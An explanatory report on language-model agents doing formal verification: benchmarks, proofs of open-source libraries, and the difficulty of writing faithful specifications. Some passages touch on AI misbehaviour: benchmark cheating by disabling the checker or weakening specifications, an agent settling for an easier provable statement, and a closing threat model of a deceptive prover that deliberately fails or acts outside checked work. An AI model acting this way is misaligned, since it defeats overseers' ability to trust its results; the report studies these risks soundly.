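Informal mathematics probably matters most when the agent decides what to prove. On the second day of the Fermat run, for example, Anthropic's log shows Claude reviewing Lean statements for one case of a theorem about elliptic curves. Claude checked by hand that an explicit formula maps one curve to another, then listed the three rational points on the second curve. Checks like this can expose a false statement before an agent spends days trying to prove it.

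Agents can also adapt an argument from an older proof. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 to verify one stage of a compiler. The stage gives a name to every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y be g(x), then compute f(y)", and the proof has to show that this doesn't change what programs mean. Human experts had spent several months on the proof for a closely related stage. Paraskevopoulou told the model to adapt their technique and guided it, but she wrote none of the proof code. A restricted prover could in principle learn to adapt proofs too, but it would be harder to guide in English.

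Agents need programming knowledge to write the function in the first gap. Bursuc and colleagues found that models readily produced implementations but struggled with the proofs.

Pretraining on web text can leave a model with outdated knowledge of Lean, because the language may have changed since the developer collected the text. On problems that used a new Lean feature for reasoning about programs, the models in the 2025 tests had a combined success rate of only 7.6%. In one set of experiments, Yao's prompts recommended newer tactics by name because older training text contained few examples of them. A prover trained on current Lean code would start with an advantage on such features.

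Very little in the loop requires knowledge of politics, psychology or persuasion, which gives some reason to think a prover could be trained on mathematics and code alone. But the models that do well in the loop today learned mathematics and programming alongside many other subjects, so their success can't show how much of that other material they needed.

### The design of the vericoding benchmark

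The benchmark team uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write a program and its proof from a formal specification. In "vibe coding", by contrast, a model writes a program from a casual description, without a proof. The team came from MIT and the Beneficial AI Foundation, a non-profit, and included the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Tegmark later supervised Yao's thesis.

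The benchmark has 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verification tool for the programming language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. The team collected problems from existing verification benchmarks, ordinary programming exercises and the documentation of numerical libraries. It deleted any existing programs and proofs, leaving gaps for the models to fill. To get more problems, it had language models translate specifications from one language to another. A model then compared each translation with the original, and the team inspected a random sample by hand. After quality checks, 10,868 specifications remained.

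Nine general models each got five attempts per problem, or ten on the hardest set, which concerns arithmetic on very large numbers. The models had no search tool, and after a failed attempt they received only the failing file and its error messages. The harness rejected known forms of cheating, such as switching off the checker or weakening the specification until any program would satisfy it.

At least one of the nine models solved 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These headline results combine all the models' successes, so they overstate how well any single model did. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny with 67.5%, and GPT-5 did best in Verus with 30.9% and in Lean with 17.9%. The Lean figures exclude a separate group of 4,006 problems with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 42%.

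### Why the languages differ

Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to an SMT solver, an automatic program that decides whether certain kinds of logical formula can be true. The model supplies hints, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. In Lean the model has to choose the proof steps itself, although some tactics automate large parts of the work. Dafny users have to trust the solver and the software that translates programs into formulas for it, which is a much larger trusted base than Lean's small kernel.

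Verus also uses a solver, but its score was barely half of Dafny's. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Rust is the reason. Dafny's integers can be any size, but Rust programs store integers in a fixed number of bits, so the proof must also show that no sum is too large to fit. Verus is also newer, and models have had less of it in their training data.

For Lean, they suspected that developers had trained models mainly on mathematical theorems and much less on proofs about programs. They also pointed to their own harness, which gave the models feedback only five times per problem, while a person writing Lean sees the proof state change after every line.

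### From 27% to 95% in Lean

Yao's results indicate that the harness mattered a lot. He took 423 of the Lean problems from the sets with the most reliable specifications. These were slightly easier than average, since the nine 2025 models had together solved about 31% of them. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them in a version of the original harness. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them a year earlier, so a newer model alone made little difference.

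He then let the models reason at length before answering, keep the whole conversation from one attempt to the next, and search Lean's mathematical library.

| Model | Original harness | New loop, 10 calls | New loop, 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 36.6% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 29.6% | not run |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% | 38.1% |
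| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 19.4% | not run |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 14.2% | 24.6% |

GPT-5.4 submitted fewer than four proofs per problem on average within ten calls, while the original harness allowed up to five, so extra attempts at the checker do not explain the rise to 60%. Memorisation is not a good explanation either. GPT-5.4 may have seen some solutions in training, since the problems had been public for months, but a model that had memorised them should have done well in the original harness too. Yao introduced the three changes together, so his results don't show how much each one contributed.

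The best score on these problems is 95.0%, from May 2026, and Yao concluded that strong models had nearly saturated the benchmark. At the time, OpenAI had a more capable model than GPT-5.4.

The large-number problems took the most calls to solve. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 62 after 20 calls per problem, 42 after 30 and 54 after 50. Yao suspected that the agent tended to keep its first strategy too long, so he tested a supervising agent that sent out helpers with different strategies, all within the same 50-call limit. This system solved only 67.8% of the full set. A later version that let the helpers keep their earlier conversations solved more of the medium-difficulty problems with less text, but a single uninterrupted agent was still better on the hardest.

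The loop is also cheap on problems of this size. At list prices, GPT-5.4's ten-call run cost about $65 for all 423 problems, or roughly 26 cents for each one it solved. Yao's estimate assumes that the supplier charges nothing for rereading earlier parts of a conversation, so a real bill would be somewhat higher. But most of the problems need fewer than 100 lines of code, and production software is far larger.

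### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem published a test on real software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used free software by fuzzing.

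Fuzzing needs a small test program for each part of a library under test. The program passes arbitrary bytes to the library, for example to a routine that opens an image, and the tester watches for crashes. Even a very fast fuzzer covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different inputs of just eight bytes, and trying them all at a million tests per second would take over 500,000 years.

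Anthropic turned the checks that fuzz tests make into properties to prove. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a theorem for each of 239 test programs, stating that the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them. Claude also patched code where it found bugs.

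The proofs cover only programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. Most servers use other processors, and a proof about one compiled version does not automatically apply to another. The proofs also assume a single thread, a fixed memory budget and a particular model of how Linux behaves, and they do not cover functions that no test program reaches. A routine could decode every image wrongly and still satisfy the theorem if it never crashed.

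Anthropic is also publishing specifications for programs that Claude could not prove, so 239 is a count of successes and not a success rate.

The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per test program, many times the length of the proof behind the CompCert compiler. Proofs about machine code are long because they must account for each instruction, so the number of lines is a poor measure of difficulty. But at this length no person will ever read the proofs, so confidence in them has to come from the kernel.

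The work took a few weeks. Anthropic's post names 15 authors, and even if all had worked full-time for four weeks, the total would be 60 person-weeks, or a little over one person-year. This excludes any time people had already spent on the tools, including the formal model of the processor.

People had also done much of the specification work years earlier, when they wrote the fuzz tests. "This program never crashes" means nearly the same thing for an image library as for a compression library, and the prover needs no knowledge of images to prove it. A prover trained only on code and mathematics could plausibly do this part of the job. Patching the bugs takes wider knowledge of programming, because a patch has to remove the crash without breaking what the library's users rely on.

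### How other verification groups use the models

Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 also prove properties of compiled code, but for the x86 processors found in most PCs and servers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program, including its copy of the standard C library. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Working on the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler, and the same method can cover programs written in different languages. Zellic and V12 planned from the start to combine frontier models with guidance from human experts.

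A researcher at zkSecurity goes further and does without a compiler. Claude Code runs in a loop, writing programs directly in RISC-V assembly (the readable form of machine code) and proving them correct in Lean. The programs run inside systems that produce cryptographic evidence of a computation, where bugs are very hard to trace afterwards. The method comes from a 2013 paper, which the researcher read about ten years ago and wanted to try, but was put off by the work of writing the proofs by hand. The removal test gives its clearest result for this project, which would probably not have started without the model.

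Sequent, a London start-up, sells the workflow as a product. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes how engineers state a rule in plain language, such as that no user may withdraw more than their balance. The company's AI tool, Alan, then searches for a proof, and a separate proof assistant called HOL4, which contains no AI, checks each step. Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost money in 2023 when attackers exploited a compiler bug that Sequent's chief executive had accidentally introduced two years earlier. For one type of Curve's trading pools, Alan has proved that no sequence of actions lets a user take more than a set amount from depositors. Because Alan accepts rules in plain English, it almost certainly contains a pretrained language model, even if a narrower prover could handle the proof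 search.

The Beneficial AI Foundation tested nine commercial and open models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others on its benchmark. It is also behind Signal Shot, which *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) cites as an attempt to verify a major application from end to end. Gavran thinks AI coding is the main reason for the new interest in verification, because agents write programs that nobody fully understands, which creates a need for proofs, and also make those proofs easier to produce.

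Most of these workflows still need an expert. Galois, which has long specialised in verification, wrote *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* when Claude Code was new. It found the agent surprisingly good at many complex proof steps, but the human author had to act as its "project manager". The Fermat run in August needed much less supervision, but it had unusual advantages. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), mathematicians had spent years developing methods to encode such a complex proof, and a community effort to finish the formalization had been under way since 2024.

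The loop can also run for a long time and still fail. Fiducia's *claude vs student rocq proof* describes four days of work on one Rocq proof, sometimes with several agents in parallel. After more than 3,000 rounds of compiling and fixing, and about $3,000 in charges, five lemmas still had no proof. Claude kept producing proof scripts that were nearly right but never compiled cleanly. The checker's output doesn't show whether the next hundred rounds will succeed, so a team with a fixed schedule has to decide when to stop.

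### General agents and specialised provers

For several years the strongest Lean provers were specialised systems. Developers trained a network to suggest proof steps, rewarded it whenever the checker accepted a complete proof, and combined it with a program that searched through many possible steps. AlphaProof is the best-known example. Other teams gave a general model Lean tools without training it further. COPRA, an early example, used GPT-4. The more recent Numina-Lean-Agent is Claude Code with a larger set of Lean tools.

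In a survey of the field, Yao judges such general agents "competitive with specialized provers on standard benchmarks". Most of those benchmarks consist of competition mathematics, and the most common one no longer distinguishes the best provers. Seed-Prover, a specialised system, had already solved 99.6% of it by August 2025, and provers with almost the same score can still differ widely on harder problems.

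There is less evidence comparing specialised provers with general models on software. The 95.0% in Lean, the 123 libraries and the compiler proof all came from general models. Yao did not run a specialised prover on his 423 problems, and neither did Bursuc and colleagues in 2025, so the figures don't directly measure the gap. The benchmark team suspected that general models were held back in 2025 because their Lean training focused more on mathematics. If so, a prover trained mainly on competition problems would probably have the same weakness to a greater degree.

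A fair comparison would also have to give both provers the same loop. The new loop and larger budget raised GPT-5.4's score by 70 percentage points, while a year of progress in the underlying model had raised it by two. A specialised prover that wrote each proof in one go, with no library search and no record of its earlier errors, could score far below a general agent for reasons largely unrelated to their training data. For the same reason, 2025 scores from the old harness are poor evidence of any model's limits, whether specialised or general.

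### Where DeepSeek-Prover-V2 came from

Specialised provers often depend on general models. DeepSeek built the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the base weights of its general model, DeepSeek-V3, and also used V3 to help write the training data. It prompted V3 to break a difficult theorem into smaller steps, explain the plan in ordinary mathematical language and write an outline in Lean, leaving the proof of each step blank. A smaller prover then tried to fill in the missing proofs. When it succeeded, DeepSeek combined the completed proof with V3's explanation to make a training example. Many of the theorems were machine translations of informal problems. DeepSeek then trained the prover on more theorems with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when Lean accepted a proof.

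Specialised training appears to have added a good deal to the prover's skill, beyond what general pretraining provided. In the 2025 vericoding tests, DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of the same general model, solved 36% of the Dafny problems but almost none of the Lean ones. It had no tools and little feedback, so the tests may understate its ability.

A developer who wanted a knowledge-restricted version of this prover would have to replace its training examples as well as its starting weights. The examples contain V3's plans, and a new network trained on them would pick up some of V3's ways of reasoning. The developer would need another source of problems and another source of plans, such as human-written proofs or the prover's own earlier successes, but could keep the reward from Lean.

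## Translating requirements and drafting specifications

A prover needs a formal statement to prove before it can start. The vericoding benchmark included one with every problem, and existing fuzz tests largely provided the statements for the 123 open-source libraries. Many projects start with only a sentence in a company policy, a protocol standard written in English, or an engineer who can explain what the system is for.

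### Translation and drafting

Turning informal requirements into Lean involves two tasks. Autoformalization is the translation of an existing statement, and the result is correct if it means the same as the original. Specification drafting is deciding what to require where the informal text has gaps, so there is no original to compare the result with.

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, draws a similar distinction. One of his examples is a request to remove the duplicates from a list of integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, that could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Lean can express either reading exactly. But the request doesn't specify which one the user wanted, so a model that writes the specification without clarification makes that choice for the user.

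A single sentence often needs both kinds of work. *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-Generated Outputs for Requirement Verification* (Gupte and Ramesh, 2025) gives an example from General Motors. The requirement was to switch on a seatbelt reminder when the belt is unfastened and the vehicle is in motion. A language model formalized it twice, once with motion as a true-or-false variable and once as a whole number, and both fit the English. Motion could mean a speed above zero or a gear other than park, and those definitions give different results for a car waiting at a red light. Someone with some knowledge of cars has to choose between them.

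### Why the kernel can check neither

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement and never receives the English sentence. If the translation dropped a condition, the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the statement without it. Tools for other languages have the same limit. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) notes that its verifier shows that a C program conforms to the generated contract, which is weaker than showing that it conforms to the original requirement.

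A better kernel could not fix this either, because what the user wants may not be written down anywhere. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct. With drafting, even the user may need time to decide, because the specification may cover a case they have never considered.

### A rule that a useless program satisfies

Suppose the company with the WireGuard network has a policy that says "a revoked device is sent no new keys". Three relations are enough to formalize it:

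- Revoked(d, t): by step t, an administrator has revoked device d;
- Sends(d, b, t): at step t, the control program sends device d the key of device b;
- Holds(d, b, t): at step t, device d holds the key of device b.

A translator might then write:

∀ d, b, t: Revoked(d, t) → ¬Sends(d, b, t)

The formula means that, for any two devices and any step, if the first device is revoked, the program does not send it the second device's key. This rules out sending a revoked device any key, including a new one. It is hard to find an error in the translation.

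Suppose a control program hands out all the allowed keys at step 0 and never sends, replaces or deletes a key after that. The proof that it meets the rule has two cases. At step 0, no device is revoked, so the "if" part of the formula is false. At every later step, the program sends nothing, so the "then" part is true. The formula holds in both cases, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof.

At step 5 an administrator revokes a stolen laptop. The laptop and the file server have held each other's keys since step 0, so the thief can still read the files.

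A stronger rule covers the old keys as well:

∀ d, b, t: Revoked(d, t) ∧ ¬Revoked(b, t) → ¬Holds(b, d, t)

Under this rule, no device in good standing may hold the key of a revoked one. The program above breaks the rule at step 5, because the file server is in good standing and still holds the revoked laptop's key, so the program cannot be proved to follow the rule. The rule doesn't limit what the laptop itself holds, because a control program cannot delete anything from a stolen machine, and the laptop's old keys are useless once every other machine has deleted the laptop's key. Whoever drafts the rule has to know both of those facts.

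A useless program can also satisfy the stronger rule by never handing out any keys, which keeps out revoked devices along with everyone else. Lahiri describes a real specification with the same flaw, which GPT-4 wrote in Dafny for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required the result to contain only elements that appear in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixed the specification by requiring every common element to appear in the result.

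The same repair works for the network. Let Allowed(b, d, t) mean that at step t both devices are enrolled, neither is revoked, and policy lets them communicate:

∀ b, d, t: ¬Revoked(b, t) → (Holds(b, d, t) ↔ Allowed(b, d, t))

This version rules out both useless programs, but no real network can satisfy it, because offline machines can't delete an old key immediately. The rule needs a time limit, and the policy doesn't specify one. Ten minutes may be fine for a printer but far too long for the payroll server.

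### How often translations are faithful

Translation is easiest to measure in textbook mathematics, because textbook writers have usually tried to leave nothing ambiguous. For *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) collected 227 statements from four open university textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled in Lean and two language models from different companies each scored its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 got 87.2% of the statements to compile, but only 57.7% were accepted. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and confirmed that 54 were wrong.

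To avoid one of the errors, the agent needed to know a convention of Lean's mathematics library that no textbook mentions. According to the original theorem, a nonempty set of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's Lean version follows this almost word for word. But Lean's library assigns an inverse to every matrix, using the zero matrix when no real inverse exists. The set that contains only the zero matrix is therefore closed under products and inverses in Lean's sense but doesn't contain the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

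Compiler feedback helps less with translation than with proof. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, of which 45 were accepted. With compiler feedback, 203 compiled and 127 were accepted, so the number that compiled but were not accepted rose from 9 to 76. An agent that keeps editing a translation until it compiles can lose part of the original meaning.

Newer models do far better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools, got 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements to compile. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted translations of 83.3% of the statements from each model. Zhang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review the 54 rejections. The review attributed only four to mistranslation, and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge or problems in the textbook statements. If every other translation that compiled was right,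 the two models were faithful on about 94% and 95% of the statements. These figures are upper limits, because nobody rechecked the accepted translations and Opus was partly reviewing its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training.

Results are much worse on harder mathematics, though for a slightly older model. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on 178 theorems at postgraduate to research level, many with several conclusions, and requires both a formal statement and a proof of each. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and extra Lean tools produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the theorems, but code that also matched the intended theorem for only 11.2%. Fewer than one in five of its machine-checked results therefore proved what the problem asked for. Requiring a proof may be part of the reason, since an agent that can't prove the intended statement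 may settle for a similar one that it can prove.

Requirements for software and machines fall between these two sets in difficulty, because they usually involve simpler mathematics than research theorems but are rarely written as carefully as textbooks.

### VERINA and the value of asking questions

Two Lean benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, test whether a model can write a specification for a program from an English description. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) has 189 tasks. In one, the program must remove the element at position k from a list. The model must write a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs (k must be smaller than the length of the list), and a postcondition, which defines a correct output. Here the postcondition has three clauses: the result is one element shorter, everything before position k is unchanged, and everything after it moves one place toward the front.

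An automatic evaluator compares the model's specification with one that people wrote or checked. It first looks for a proof that the two agree. If it finds none, it tries the new specification on examples, typically about five correct cases and twelve incorrect ones. The specification fails if it is too loose or too strict. (The literature calls these properties soundness and completeness, but VERINA and Lahiri use the two words in opposite senses.)

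OpenAI's o3 had the best score in 2025, at 52.3%. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 and also tried letting an AI ask questions first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the description, asked a simulated developer up to three or up to ten questions, and wrote a clearer description in English. One of four models then translated the new description into Lean.

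| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The questions led to a gain of at most 12 tasks out of 189, and none of the changes is statistically clear, even though the simulated developer was far better informed than most real developers would be. It was another copy of Sonnet 4.6 with access to the reference specification and the tests. Where scores fell, most of the decline came from the postconditions. A more detailed description gives the model more to express in Lean and therefore more chances to make a mistake.

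A more elaborate procedure scored higher with an older model. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 86.6% with Claude Opus 4.5. The system splits the description into small requirements and generates tests for each one. When a test fails, the system repairs only the clause for that requirement. It gets the correct output for each test by running a reference program, which a project verifying new software doesn't have yet. A model can write one, but then both the tests and the specification depend on the model's interpretation of the English.

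VERINA's scores measure translation more than drafting. VERINA reports that many of the original descriptions were too short and ambiguous to write a specification from, so they were lengthened by hand, which settled many of the decisions a drafter would face. The scores also somewhat understate the models' ability, because the evaluator sometimes can't determine whether a specification is right and counts those cases as failures.

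### CLEVER and its faulty answer key

In *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a specification without seeing the human one, then must prove that the two are equivalent. It must then write the program and prove it correct. The 161 problems come from HumanEval, an old set of short Python exercises. In the original tests, the best systems completed the whole sequence for one problem.

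Errors in the human specifications contributed a lot to the low score. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on the benchmark and examined their failures. They found errors in 80 of the 161 human specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. People had spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and another 15 reviewing it.

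In 21 of the faulty specifications, the author had misinterpreted the English. Errors in writing the Lean were more common overall, and the most frequent, found in 15 problems, was writing "P and Q" where the author meant "if P then Q". The same error would change the key rule from "if a device is revoked, nobody holds its key" to "every device is revoked and nobody holds its key", and both versions compile in Lean without errors.

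Over several runs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 wrote an arguably valid specification for nearly every problem, but it proved its specification equivalent to the human one for only 67. Under the benchmark's rules, it completed the full sequence for 59. On problems of this size, Claude's specifications seem to have had far fewer errors than the human ones. However, the agents judged whether specifications were valid, though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's verdicts. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so Claude may have seen its problems in training.

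For 13 further problems, the human specification was sound but no agent ever matched it, because the English allowed more than one reading. Many disagreements were about edge-case inputs, such as an empty list. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out every reasonable reading for the 105 problems it had failed to match in its second run. Its 290 candidates matched the human specification for only 11 problems. Some of the human specifications were faulty and therefore hard to match, but even when they were sound, Claude's candidates often didn't include the reading the author intended.

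### Translating back, and asking another model

Projects use indirect checks because they cannot directly compare a specification with what someone meant. The weak key rule is hard for these checks to catch because the translation is faithful and the flaw is in the policy itself.

One check is to have a model translate the Lean back into English and to compare the result with the original. This can expose a dropped condition or a reversed inequality. But it would miss the problem with the weak key rule, which translates back as "a revoked device is sent no keys" and so agrees with the policy. It can also hide a technical error. A model would naturally translate the faulty matrix statement as "closed under products and inverses", and a reader would see nothing wrong with it.

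Another is to ask a different model to judge the translation. Zhang and colleagues give a formula that shows how this check loses value as translators improve. Suppose a share e of the translations that compile are wrong, and the judge rejects a share f of the good ones and accepts a share m of the bad ones. Then the share of its rejections that are real errors is:

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

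When f and m are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. When only 1% of the translations are wrong, that figure falls to 8%, or about eleven false alarms for every real error. The judge can still be useful for ranking translators, but it is an inefficient way to find the last few errors, and a safety guarantee depends on finding them.

Judging long texts is harder still. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on linking parts of an informal text to their formal counterparts. The models' combined score was 37.6% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong links. A model that cannot reliably match formal lines to the sentences they represent is unlikely to audit a specification hundreds of lines long well.

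### Proving two versions equivalent

Two people, or two models, can formalize the same requirement separately and then use a prover to try to show that the results are equivalent. The kernel can confirm any proof it finds, so a positive result is certain, but a failure to find a proof is much weaker evidence that the two versions differ. Zhang and colleagues could prove only 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations equivalent, although most of the others were probably equivalent too. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends counting such failures as inconclusive.

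Even a successful proof can mislead. Two people starting from the company's policy could both write the weak key rule, and their versions would agree. Two specifications can also count as equivalent when no program can satisfy either one, because CLEVER defined equivalence to mean that exactly the same programs satisfy both. Sosso and colleagues found two cases of this.

In another example from the General Motors work, Gupte and Ramesh had a model formalize two wordings of a seatbelt requirement and got a Lean proof that they were equivalent. But under one wording the chime sounds when the speed is at least a set threshold, and under the other when it is greater than the threshold, so the two differ when the speed equals the threshold. This difference must have been lost before Lean checked the proof, either in the translation or when people matched up the variables of the two versions by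 hand.

Han and colleagues reduce the problem of failed proofs by breaking the intended theorem T into simpler consequences S₁, …, Sₙ that together are equivalent to T. They accept a new statement if it implies each of the Sᵢ and the Sᵢ together imply it. These smaller proofs are easier to find, and the results agreed with expert judgment in 98.8% of cases, against 80.6% when searching directly for a proof of equivalence. But someone has to write a correct version of T first, so the method suits a benchmark, which can reuse T for every system it tests, better than a project still trying to get its first version right.

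### Testing a specification

A specification can also be tested on examples before anyone has written the program. Lahiri describes a method that uses inputs with known correct outputs. The specification should accept each correct input-output pair and reject it when the output is changed to a wrong one. An automated tool used this method to find that the empty list satisfied the "strong" Dafny specification.

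For the network, an example is a short history of events. In one history, an administrator revokes the laptop at step 5, but the file server still holds the laptop's key at step 6. The weak rule accepts this history and the stronger one rejects it, so the test distinguishes the two rules if somebody thinks to include this history.

Testing a specification against altered programs can expose some gaps that its writers did not think of. A tool can take a working control program, delete or change one line at a time, and report each changed program that still satisfies the specification. If it deletes the line that removes old keys and the weak rule still holds, that is a reason to look at the rule again. The tool can do this without any information about networks, but the person reviewing the report has to understand them to recognise which changes matter, because many are harmless.

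A specification can do well on tests and still guarantee almost nothing. Nair and colleagues deliberately built one that accepted all the correct outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, but whose precondition accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle. Any program would meet such a specification, because it applies only to inputs that never arise. Separate tests of the precondition catch this fault, but as *VerusEval* (2026) says of its own checks, tests give evidence only about a finite sample of cases.

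### What people catch and miss

Only human reviewers can check a formal statement against what the user actually wants, but even experts find formal statements difficult to read. Three reviewers scored the faulty matrix theorem 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues had people assess a random sample of translations from another system, and pairs of reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of them. A second annotator had reviewed each of CLEVER's human-written specifications, and half were still wrong.

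People may judge concrete cases better than formulas. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which they disagree. It shows the user one such input with a possible output and asks whether that output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they assessed correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder. The study was small and was about code, so it doesn't prove the method works for specifications.

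It would suit the key rule, though. A network administrator can answer this question without reading any Lean: "You revoked the laptop at 10:00. At 10:05 the file server still accepts it. Is that allowed?" The answer shows that the rule is too weak.

### ARIA's tools for writing and auditing

ARIA set out to build tools for this sort of exchange. Its February 2025 call for the programme's software and user interfaces describes software that would help people with different interests in a system to state what they consider safe. An expert and an AI assistant would then write the world model and specification together, much as programmers already work with AI coding tools. The expert would audit and edit the result. If the verifier found a counterexample, they would revise the model or the specification and try again.

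Two of the planned features deal with errors that a proof cannot reveal. The first would show people sample runs of the modelled system after the proof succeeded. A run in which a revoked laptop opens a file would expose the weak rule even to someone who had approved the formula. The second would compare the world model with data from the real system as it runs. If a file server reconnected with an old key that, according to the model, it couldn't have, the software could raise an alarm. This check comes late, but it is one of the few that test the model against the world rather than against another description of it.

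The call describes a plan, so it reports no results. It does not specify which language model would act as the assistant, and experts would stay in charge of the final text.

The Topos Institute's CatColab, a web-based editor in which several people can build a formal model together, is meant for the same stage of the work. Users assemble diagrams whose mathematical meaning is fixed in advance. This rules out some of the errors possible when writing raw Lean, although a diagram can omit an important fact as easily as a formula can.

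### Where the knowledge comes from

ARIA's SAILS project gives an idea of what drafting a world model involves. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead a team that studies pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes. It's unclear from ARIA's description whether a language model drafted any of them.

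The interviews suggest a limit to what general pretraining can supply. A frontier model is trained on a great deal of text about medicines and logistics, and could probably produce a reasonable first draft of a generic supply chain. Its training data is much less likely to cover how a particular company handles a late delivery, or which official rule the staff routinely work around, so someone has to ask them. The programme may include few more projects of this kind, because ARIA has cancelled its planned second round of funding for physical applications.

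Network protocols are at the other extreme, because their designers have already written down most of the relevant facts. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the message formats in a protocol standard into a small specialised language. Automatically generated tests help the agents correct their drafts. A verified compiler then turns the result into a parser, the part of a program that reads incoming messages. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats, including DNS and parts of TLS. It still needs a model that reads English well, but it needs little information from outside the standard. Some of the targets ARIA suggested to its cybersecurity teams are similar, although a complete SSH server does much more than read messages.

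The General Motors requirements are somewhere in between. Gupte and Ramesh used the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and they credit its extensive pretraining in natural language for its ability to translate requirements at all. They had to tell Lean by hand when two variable names referred to the same thing in the car, which they found the most time-consuming part of the work. They suggest that a model could do this with a dictionary of the car's systems, but someone would then need a way to check the model's matches.

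Much of the checking requires no knowledge beyond mathematics and code. A prover trained only on those could try to prove two formulas equivalent, confirm that at least one input satisfies a precondition, or run a specification against a thousand examples. It could also search for the least useful program that meets a rule. For the weak key rule, it might well find a program that never changes its keys, but someone who knows why companies revoke stolen laptops' access would then have to recognize that the program is unacceptable.

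## Does proof checking make the prover's training irrelevant?

Once a team has settled on a formal statement, it only needs a proof, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. If a valid proof is enough for safety, it makes no difference whether the prover was trained only on Lean files or on most of the internet, and restricting its knowledge would add expense without improving safety.

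### The argument from cheap checking

ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), which describes a soundness theorem verified in Lean, applies the same reasoning to all the automation that helps people build proofs.

The argument is strongest if we assume the prover is hostile. Suppose a general model is deceptive, understands people very well and aims to harm the company with the WireGuard network. The company asks it to prove that the control program never leaves a revoked device with access. If the model returns an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. If it returns a valid one, the statement is true. If it returns nothing, the company knows no more than before. The model's aims and knowledge don't change what the company can conclude in any of these cases.

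This reasoning depends on four premises:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The specification and the world model express what people meant.
- The prover affects the world only through the work that the checker has approved.
- The prover does not choose to fail where success matters.

None of the premises mentions training, but a prover's training can affect whether they hold.

### How far to trust the checker

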